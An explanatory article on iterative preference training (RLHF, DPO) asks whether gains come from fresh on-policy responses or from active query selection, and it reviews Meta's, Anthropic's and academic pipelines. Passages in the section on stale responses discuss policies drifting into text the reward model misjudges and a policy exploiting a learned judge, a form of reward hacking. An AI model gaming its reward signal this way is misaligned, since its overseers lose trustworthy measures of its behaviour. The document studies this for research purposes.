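# Where the gains of iterative RLHF come from: fresh on-policy data or active query selection

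## Preference training in rounds, and the two things a new round can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. Developers apply RLHF after pretraining, mostly to improve qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as helpfulness or the quality of a summary. The annotator may be a person, but many published experiments use another model instead because people are slow and expensive.

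In the simplest form of preference training, a developer collects one dataset of comparisons and trains on it once. Developers of large systems, including Meta with Llama 2, have instead worked in rounds, collecting new comparisons after each round of training and then training again. This usually produces better models, and there are two different explanations. The first is freshness, meaning that the responses compared in a new round come from the current model instead of an older one. The second is selection, meaning that the developer can use the earlier labels to decide which comparisons to have labeled next. If freshness accounts for nearly all of the improvement, a developer can draw comparisons at random from the newest model and doesn't need a method for choosing them.

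### From a preference label to a trained policy

The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as the winner $y_w$ and the other as the loser $y_l$.

To turn labels into a training signal, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one response beats the other:

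$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that learns these scores from preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

a loss that grows when the network ranks the loser above the winner. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for straying:

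$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the policy before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it.

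Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two responses to one prompt meet. Putting the result into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

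$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This formula doesn't require the policy to generate any text during training. That makes DPO attractive, because training is stable and takes little compute, but it is also why the origin of the data matters so much. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a recent tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), classifies DPO as learning "without online generations".

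### One round

The loop is older than its use on chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents in Atari games and simulated robots. As the agent acted, the system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a person said which clip in each pair was better. A reward model was trained on these answers while the agent learned from the reward model's scores.

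A current version for language models looks much the same. In the online DPO set-up of Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, and sample $M$ responses to each from the current policy.
2. Form pairs from those responses. They are the candidate pool: everything that could go to the annotator.
3. Choose $K$ pairs per prompt, at random or by a rule.
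4. Buy labels for the chosen pairs.
5. Update the policy with the DPO loss, and start again from the updated policy.

Offline training performs these steps once, usually with responses from another model. Iterative training repeats them a few times with large batches, and online training repeats them at nearly every update. The refresh interval is the number of labels or updates before a newer policy supplies the responses.

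Freshness is therefore a matter of degree. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the current model "or a recent checkpoint thereof". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a fixed dataset, samples from a different policy, and samples from the current policy or its recent steps. Even a static dataset can start out fresh. The original DPO recipe samples its pairs from the model that training starts from, so they go stale only as the policy changes. Many practitioners skip this step and reuse public datasets, which for most policies are stale from the first update.

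### How stale responses do harm

A reward model's scores can become unreliable during training because the model learned from responses that an earlier policy wrote, and training moves the policy towards kinds of text that no annotator compared. Length is a familiar example. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) points out that outputs grow longer after RLHF. Suppose annotators compared summaries of 30 to 60 words and mostly preferred the longer one. A reward model could fit those labels by learning that longer is better, and it would then still reward extra length at 300 words.

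More labels of the old kind need not cure this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model of limited size cannot match human judgement everywhere, so fitting concentrates its accuracy where the data lie. Write $\theta^\circ$ for the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from the starting policy, and $\theta^*$ for those with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi^i$. Then, by definition,

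$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ \geq\ \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

and the gap can persist however many old pairs the annotators label. If the reward model could represent human judgement exactly, enough old data would close it (the old policy gives every response at least a tiny probability). So the argument depends on the reward model being imperfect, which is a safe assumption, and its force depends on how imperfect.

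*D2PO* (2024) measured how often a fixed reward model agreed with the true reward about which of two responses from the current policy was better. In most settings, agreement fell as training went on, at some points to about 50%, which is chance level.

Policy drift is not by itself enough to ruin a reward, though. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward came from a language-model judge whose stated probabilities had been adjusted to match how often it was right. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model, with 25,600 samples per run, the reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy, and the policy never learned to exploit the judge. The questions had known correct answers, which give a judge a fixed standard even when the style of the responses changes. A judge of essays has much less of a fixed standard, so the result probably carries over only in part.

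The standard defence is the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also limits how much the policy can improve.

DPO has no reward model to mislead, and stale data hurt it by a different route: the loss constrains the policy only on the responses in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. There are three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the dataset holds a single label: $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the policy gives these two responses the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

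$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever $a$ is. A policy that writes $y_1$ every time attains it. So does one that writes $y_1$ a tenth of the time and spends the other nine tenths on $y_3$, a response that nobody has ever judged. The KL-penalised objective forbids that second policy, because the reference model never writes $y_3$.

This is a limiting case, since real language models never assign a response exactly zero probability, but Xu and colleagues found a milder version when they trained small networks on eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. A fresh round repairs the fault because a policy that has drifted to $y_3$ will write $y_3$, and the annotator will see it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the large-scale version, in which the policy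 ends up writing text that looks nothing like the training pairs and the loss goes on optimising for the wrong distribution.

It is harder to tell how much a fresh round helps. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on a public safety dataset and got 71.8% safe responses. Four rounds on the model's own responses raised this to 99.9%, but those rounds also used a learned reward model to label the new pairs and updated the reference model each time. Without any new responses, deleting the old pairs in which both responses had the same safety label had already raised the figure to 95.8%. Helpfulness was poor with or without the new responses.

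### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Labels cost money, and a policy can generate far more response pairs than anyone will label. An acquisition function scores each candidate query by how useful its label would probably be, and the annotator labels the highest-scoring ones. The baseline selects queries uniformly at random from the same candidate pool.

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble. They trained several reward models on resampled versions of the same labels, had each one predict the winner of every candidate pair, and queried the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If model $k$ of $K$ gives probability $p_k$ that the first response wins, and $\bar p$ is the average, the score is

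$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \bar p)^2.$$

If four reward models give 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for one pair, the average is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so the variance is 0.125. If all four give 0.5 for another pair, the average is again 0.5, but the variance is 0.

The ensemble's average prediction is a toss-up for both pairs, but only the first is worth labelling. If each model starts with a weight of 0.25 and the annotator picks the first response, reweighting the models by how well they predicted that choice gives 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. That one label provides a lot of information about which models to trust. For the second pair, the weights stay at 0.25 whichever response the annotator picks, because every model gave both responses an equal chance. The second pair is ambiguous, perhaps because the two responses are equally good, but its label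 doesn't help distinguish between the models.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, built this distinction into a criterion known as BALD. With $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, it scores a query by

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k),$$

the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The first pair scores about 0.40 bits and the second scores 0. A rule that used only the first term would rate them the same, and Houlsby and colleagues note that such rules can query noisy points over and over. For text this is a real hazard. According to Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, human labellers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

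Ensemble variance has weaknesses. Models trained on the same labels may have the same gaps, so zero variance is weak evidence that their predictions are correct. When queries are chosen in batches, the highest-scoring pairs are often near-copies of one another, and labeling more than one of them adds little information. Melo and colleagues counter this with a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule "a crude approximation" to the value of a query.

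Selection can also act on either prompts or response pairs. Oh and colleagues first keep the prompts on which the policy's responses are most varied (highest entropy), then the pairs with the largest gap in the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, select only responses. The first is the one that scores highest under a randomly drawn member of the ensemble, and the second is the one that maximises the variance of the predicted preference between the two. Unlike selecting prompts, selecting pairs changes which of its own responses to a given prompt the model learns from, and these may be quite untypical of what it writes.

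### Splitting the gain

Crossing the two factors gives four kinds of training, all of which exist.

| | Queries drawn at random | Queries chosen by an acquisition function |
|---|---|---|
| Stale responses | DPO on a fixed dataset | Selection from a fixed pool, as in Melo and colleagues |
| Fresh responses | Online DPO, as in the random arm of Oh and colleagues | The loops of Christiano and colleagues and Liu and colleagues |

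*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) also belongs in the upper right cell. It chose its queries actively from a fixed store of recorded behaviour and collected no new behaviour from the agent, which shows that active selection does not require fresh data.

The freshness effect is the gain from replacing stale responses with fresh ones while selecting queries at random in both arms (a step down the left-hand column). The selection effect is the gain from replacing random query selection with an acquisition function while keeping responses equally fresh in both arms (a step from left to right). The selection effect has one value for stale responses and another for fresh ones, and the difference between them is the interaction.

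Suppose, hypothetically, that each method uses 20,000 labels and the resulting policies have these win rates against a fixed set of reference responses: 50% with stale data and random queries, 53% with stale data and selected queries, 60% with fresh data and random queries, and 68% with fresh data and selected queries. The total gain is 18 points. Selection adds 3 points on stale data and 8 on fresh data, an interaction of 5 points. Counting freshness first attributes 10 points to freshness and 8 to selection, while counting selection first attributes 3 to selection and 15 to freshness. Both splits are correct, and more data wouldn't decide between them, because 5 of the points appear only when the two changes are made together.

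The same gain can be measured in labels saved. Suppose the four methods, in the same order, need 40,000, 32,000, 20,000 and 10,000 labels to reach a 60% win rate.

| | Freshness credited first | Selection credited first |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate at 20,000 labels | freshness 10 points, selection 8 | selection 3 points, freshness 15 |
| Labels saved at a 60% win rate | freshness 20,000, selection 10,000 | selection 8,000, freshness 22,000 |

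The shares credited to freshness and query selection depend on the unit of measurement, even when the order of crediting is fixed. When freshness is credited first, it accounts for 56% of the win-rate gain and 67% of the labels saved. If the stale arm's win rate levels off below 60%, the number of labels saved has no finite value.

There are reasons to expect active selection to help more on fresh data than on a stale pool, and reasons to expect it to help less. An acquisition function looks for disagreement, and models disagree most about odd inputs. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) mixed 20% irrelevant noise into an image-style classification pool and found that BALD picked the noise more often than its own selection rule did. A stale pool is full of responses that the policy no longer produces, so selection there may yield informative labels about irrelevant text,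 which would make selection more useful on fresh data. However, Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already so informative that it is hard to improve on a random draw.

A study that compares only the upper left cell with the lower right cannot show how much of its gain comes from fresh data and how much from active query selection. Liu and colleagues treat online interaction and active exploration as separate properties, and ran offline, passive online and active online training. These three cells allow the gain to be attributed in only one order, first to online interaction and then to active exploration, and they don't show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

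### What else may have changed

This arithmetic assumes that the cells differ only in freshness and selection. Oh and colleagues come close to meeting that assumption for selection, since both arms use the same prompt pool, starting model, generation procedure and training budget. Few designs are as well controlled, and six things are worth checking in each.

- The label budget has to count every judgement. In the online DPO recipe of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a reward model scores all $K$ responses to a prompt and training keeps the best and the worst. That is $K$ judgements for one pair, and a form of selection besides.
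- The annotator often changes along with the responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) sampled new responses to the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from GPT-4, and had a small ranking model, PairRM, label them. If the stale arm keeps the original labels, the comparison is partly one between two annotators.
- The mix of prompts can decide the sign of the result. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data beat off-policy data by 5.72 points of win rate in mathematics and 7.02 in coding, and lost by 2.85 in creative writing and 3.29 in personal recommendations.
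- The responses generated may differ in number and in quality. A method that picks two responses out of twenty has had more chances at a good one than a method that samples two. And a stale response from a stronger model may simply be better: in *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did more for a lightly trained Mistral model than its own pairs did, though for models that had already had thorough instruction training the order reversed.
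- Synthetic labels add training data that the budget does not show. Besides the pairs that the annotator labels, Liu and colleagues train the policy on pairs labelled by their own reward-model ensemble.
- The training recipe tends to change with the rounds. Iterative DPO commonly resets the reference model at each round, as both *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* and Xu and colleagues did. Ackermann and colleagues tested a similar change alone, in reinforcement learning on a summarisation task: moving the KL reference to a more recent policy, with the old reward model and no new data, lifted the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Their full method, which also retrains the reward model on reweighted old labels, reached 71.7%. These are single runs, but 7.9 of the 12.1 points came from a setting that many iterative pipelines change as a matter of routine.

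## What the training pipelines of Meta, Anthropic and open projects show

The usual examples of preference training in rounds are two chat models: the assistant Anthropic described in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites both as demonstrations that new rounds of data can improve a model significantly. But both developers were trying to build a good assistant, and they changed several things in each round. Of the two, only Anthropic compared newer data with older data at equal dataset size.

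### New comparisons every week

Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*. Annotators wrote the prompts themselves, and they marked how much better the winning response was on a four-step scale. Meta retrained its reward models as the batches came in and used them to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Every batch was larger than the one before, and the responses got longer (a token is a word or part of one):

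| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |

The total was 1,418,091 comparisons, and the first seven batches supplied only a fifth of them.

Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected human comparisons of responses from its latest chat models. Its stated reason was to keep the reward model accurate. Each improvement in the chat model changed the kind of text it produced, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on text unlike its training data.

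Anthropic had run a similar loop a year earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers chat with it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on the combined data. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Their hypothesis was a little more specific than Meta's. They thought reward models were least reliable at high scores because the data contained few responses that good, and that a policy optimised for high scores would supply them.

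The shift that both teams worried about is large. Dong and colleagues read from one of Anthropic's plots that the policy came to give responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. Over a response of 128 tokens, the maximum in most of those runs, that is a factor of about 1.2 per token.

Meta kept the iterative rounds for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference annotations. By then Meta had moved to DPO. It trained the reward model on all available comparisons, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, whose responses came from the best models of the previous rounds. This makes sense because a reward model can still learn from old comparisons as long as newer ones cover the current policy's responses. These choices show what Meta's engineers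 settled on, but they don't measure the effect of fresh data.

Using only the newest data also had a drawback. Besides reinforcement learning, Meta trained Llama 2 by rejection sampling, which samples several responses to a prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward score. Up to V3, each version was trained this way only on samples from the previous one, and V3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best samples from all earlier versions, which Touvron and colleagues say fixed the problem, though they give no figures. The samples were single responses, not preference pairs, so the result may not apply to DPO, but it suggests that a policy can lose abilities that its most recent outputs no longer exercise.

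### What else changed between versions

Llama 2 improved from version to version. After V3, it beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version won more than 60% of comparisons. The lead was smaller with human raters, where the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which is close to even.

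It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from freshness, because V5 drew on far more labels than V1. Touvron and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when collection ended, so extra labels would probably have helped even if the responses had been old. Meta also took on more annotators, and the annotators became more practised and were told to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. Up to V4, Meta trained with rejection sampling alone, but it then followed rejection sampling with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After V3, it also added a technique for making the model keep to an instruction over a long conversation.

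To isolate the effect of fresh data, Meta would have had to train a second V5 on just as many comparisons of V1's responses, and it had no reason to pay for one. Meta's results do show that the loop works at scale, and the company kept buying new comparisons in growing numbers when it could have stopped. There is also some weak evidence that updating the reward model with new comparisons kept its scores reliable. Meta compared those scores with the scores of a more general reward model trained on open datasets, to check whether the chat model was improving only by the first model's measure. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may be why.

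As Meta collected fresh comparisons from its improving chat model, two responses to the same prompt were more often about equally good, which matters for query selection. The share of pairs that annotators marked as "negligibly better" or unsure rose steeply over the batches, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and on only 54.7% of the near-ties. Bai and colleagues saw the same drift. Their last reward model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the starting model and on 67% of those from the online policies.

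A random fresh pair probably improved the reward model less in the last week than in the first, so a good selection rule could have helped more by then. A rule based on plain uncertainty could easily do worse than random selection, because it would pick pairs whose two responses are almost equally good.

### Anthropic's comparison at equal size

Bai and colleagues divided their helpfulness data into three parts:

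- The base data were 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model, a language model with 52 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant.
- The rejection-sampling data were 52,000 comparisons. Here the starting model usually wrote 16 candidates, and a reward model trained on the base data picked the one that the crowdworker saw.
- The online data were 22,000 comparisons of responses from the successive RLHF policies.

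Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three parts to one trained on the first two. But the full dataset was about 20% larger, and the later run had better training settings. To control for both differences, the team trained one reward model on the base data alone, about 44,000 comparisons, and another on an even mixture of the three parts, about 15,000 from each, so the totals matched. They then trained one policy against each reward model, with identical settings and for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and "clearly preferred" the policy from the mixture. The paper reports the result as two curves of Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and gives no single figure for the gap.

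This comparison rules out dataset size and training settings as the whole explanation, which no other comparison from these pipelines does. It doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, because the mixture replaced roughly 30,000 base comparisons and only half of the replacements came from newer policies. The other half came from the old starting model, after a reward model had picked its best response out of 16. That is also a form of selection before labelling, though it selects for response quality rather than for how informative the label would be. A third run on only base and online data would have shown whether the newer policies mattered on their own.

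Both policies started from the model that had written the base responses, so the base data weren't stale in the ordinary sense. The online responses came from policies that had already finished an earlier run, and they resembled what the new policy would write towards the end of its training. The experiment therefore tests the effect of covering responses that a policy will write later in training more than the effect of matching the ones it writes now.

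The two runs also differed in smaller ways. Each drew part of its reinforcement-learning prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed. Bai and colleagues say that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data. They also discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. If better responses are harder to tell apart, collecting 15,000 usable online comparisons may have taken more judgements than collecting 15,000 base ones. With one run on each side, the direction of the result seems believable, but any of these differences could account for part of its size.

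### How the pairs were drawn

For Llama 2, the two responses to a prompt came from two different variants of the model, at varying temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Touvron and colleagues say this was "to maximize the diversity". This is sensible because two samples from one model at a low temperature can be nearly identical, and a label on such a pair provides very little information.

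Meta's system produced two responses from two model variants, and the annotator labelled them. Using two variants is not an acquisition function, because Meta did not score candidate pairs or reject any. For active selection, Meta could have sampled eight responses and shown the annotator whichever of the 28 possible pairs an ensemble of reward models disagreed on most. That choice would depend on what remained uncertain after earlier labelling, whereas the two-variant rule stays the same regardless of the labels.

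Collecting diverse responses also makes the data slightly less fresh. Meta sampled from both the new chat model and the previous one for the next annotation batch, so some pairs included a response from the older model. It did this partly so that the same annotations would also compare the two models. Anthropic showed crowdworkers responses from several snapshots at once because RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses. For Llama 3, Meta always took the two responses in a pair from different models, which could differ in training data and in strengths such as coding.

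Two of Meta's practices for Llama 3 come closer to active query selection. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex, to "target areas where the model lags". Like active learning, this uses earlier results to decide what to annotate next, but people chose broad kinds of prompt, and no score ranked the individual queries. Meta also trained only on pairs whose winner the annotator had marked as "better" or "significantly better", and dropped the closer ones. Because this filter relies on labels already collected, it may improve the training data but does not reduce the amount of annotation needed.

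Dong and colleagues start from something much closer to an acquisition function. In their theoretical algorithm, one policy follows the best guess from the data so far. A second policy explores by writing responses that differ from the first policy's in the ways that past comparisons leave most uncertain, without moving too far from that policy. This uncertainty has a formula when rewards are linear in known features, but not for a large neural network. They therefore use heuristics, among which they count Anthropic's and Meta's use of model variants.

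Their own recipe, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, has three iterations of 20,000 prompts each. The current policy generates $n$ responses to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. (They give $n$ as 8 in one place and 16 in another.) A reward model trained on open datasets ranks the responses in place of a human annotator. The best and worst responses form a preference pair, and DPO trains on all the pairs collected so far.

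Dong and colleagues describe picking the pair of responses with the widest gap in score as exploration, on the grounds that it makes the two responses as different as possible. But this is nearly the opposite of picking the most uncertain pair, since a wide gap makes the winner predictable. The reward model that picks the pair also labels it, so the label adds no new information about what people prefer. The policy does get a strong contrast between its own good and bad responses, which may well be useful, though for a different reason from the one in the theory.

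The results below come from two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. Higher scores are better, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO with a penalty on length | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 |

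Going from offline to iterative DPO added 8.8 points on the first benchmark and 6.7 on the second. The switch introduced both fresh responses and best-against-worst pairing. No run in the comparison paired two random responses from the current policy, so the gains can't be divided between the two changes.

The last two rows are also a reason for caution about the total. With UltraRM-13B as the annotator, the same loop scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO. Adding the length penalty nearly doubled the gain on AlpacaEval 2 but eliminated the gain on Arena-Hard. The choice of annotator and the treatment of length each changed the scores about as much as the rounds did.

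### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Some developers still train in rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. The evidence of improvement includes A/B tests, in which the developer randomly assigns users to different versions and compares how much they engage. Random assignment makes this a better comparison of two versions than Meta had for Llama 2, but a difference in engagement could still come from anything that changed between the versions.

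The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes open models trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning, with separate preference datasets for the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Separate datasets would make sense if each contained that model's own responses, but there could be other reasons for them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and language-model judges curated 26 million preference pairs from a collection of 40 million. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one on average across seven benchmarks. Such benchmarks mostly use fixed sets of responses, however, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model would stay accurate while a policy trains against it.

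Acquisition functions do appear in recent research on methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to choose which response pairs to annotate for a preference dataset. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine online training with exploration guided by the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They also changed several other things, and they present the result as a new algorithm, not as how Google trained a released model.

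Meta's accounts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Anthropic's account of its assistant describe no acquisition function. None of them reports trying one and abandoning it, so the omission is not evidence that selection fails. There are also practical reasons not to use one. Annotators in these pipelines wrote their prompts live and waited for the answers, so scoring candidates would have slowed them down. Rejection sampling caused such a delay at Anthropic, which raised crowdworkers' pay to compensate. A company that can buy 249,356 comparisons in a week also has less need than an academic group to get the most information from each one. Finally, both companies used the same comparisons to check whether a new model beat the old one, and a random sample is better for that than pairs chosen because they were hard to judge.

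## Experiments that change only where the responses come from

Neither Meta nor Anthropic trained a comparison model on stale responses while keeping everything else the same. Since 2024, several research groups have run something close to that experiment on smaller models. They compared offline with online training, and neither arm used an acquisition function to select queries.

New responses need new labels. Some groups ask the annotator again, which gives the online arm more information about what the annotator prefers. Others train a reward model on the old labels and use it to label the new responses, so both arms depend on the same human labels. A gain in the second kind of experiment requires no extra annotation, unlike a gain in the first.

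### Asking the annotator again

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, compared offline and online versions of DPO and of two related losses, IPO and SLiC. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The offline arm trained on the human labels that came with each dataset. In the online arm, the policy wrote two responses to a prompt from the same dataset, a much larger model (PaLM 2-L) picked the better one, and the policy trained on that pair at once. Human raters then compared the best model from each arm and scored responses from 1 to 5:

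| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Mean score, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

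These margins are large, and length alone does not explain them. Online DPO produced longer responses, but raters also preferred its summaries to others of similar length.

The online and offline arms had the same prompts, starting policy and loss, but their labels differed in source and number. Online training used 128 new labels from PaLM 2-L per update and overtook offline DPO on summaries after about 4,000 updates, or about 512,000 labeled pairs. The offline arm reused a fixed set of human labels and began to overfit at around 3,500 updates.

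The source of the labels mattered a great deal. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation run with smaller annotators and had another model, Gemini Pro, compare the results with offline DPO. Online DPO won 82.1% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as annotator, 46.7% with PaLM 2-S and only 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS, although the responses were equally fresh each time. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S policy with PaLM 2-XS as annotator still beat offline DPO, winning 59.4% of comparisons, so fresh responses with weak labels can do better or worse than stale responses with human labels.

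A fixed reward model was also a poor annotator. Online DPO with its labels won fewer than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with labels directly from PaLM 2-L. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) similarly warns, based on experiments with the newer Qwen2.5-3B, that its method of training a strong model on a weak model's labels may do poorly online unless the reward model is continually updated to follow the policy.

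Guo and colleagues did not include an offline arm with PaLM 2-L labels on the old pairs, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the annotator. It shows that fresh responses labeled by PaLM 2-L beat old responses labeled by humans.

### One set of labels, two ways of using it

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares an offline and an online arm that use the same golden labels. These labels came from a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons and used in place of human raters. It relabelled every pair in four public datasets and later judged the finished policies. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model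 of the same size as the policy. The proxy then labelled pairs written by the current policy, 32 per update for 4,000 updates, so the online arm trained on 128,000 fresh pairs with no additional golden labels. Both arms used the IPO loss.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. On all four datasets, online policies generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons by chatbot users. The results are plotted as curves, with no single figure for the lead. Better tuning of the online arm is unlikely to explain it, because the team tried several learning rates, penalties and run lengths for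 the offline arm and only one setting for the online arm.

Before preference training, they had also fine-tuned the starting policy on all the responses in the datasets, both preferred and rejected. The offline pairs therefore resembled the policy's own outputs at first and stopped resembling them only as training changed the policy. So the gap measures how much the offline arm lost because its responses were not updated along with the policy.

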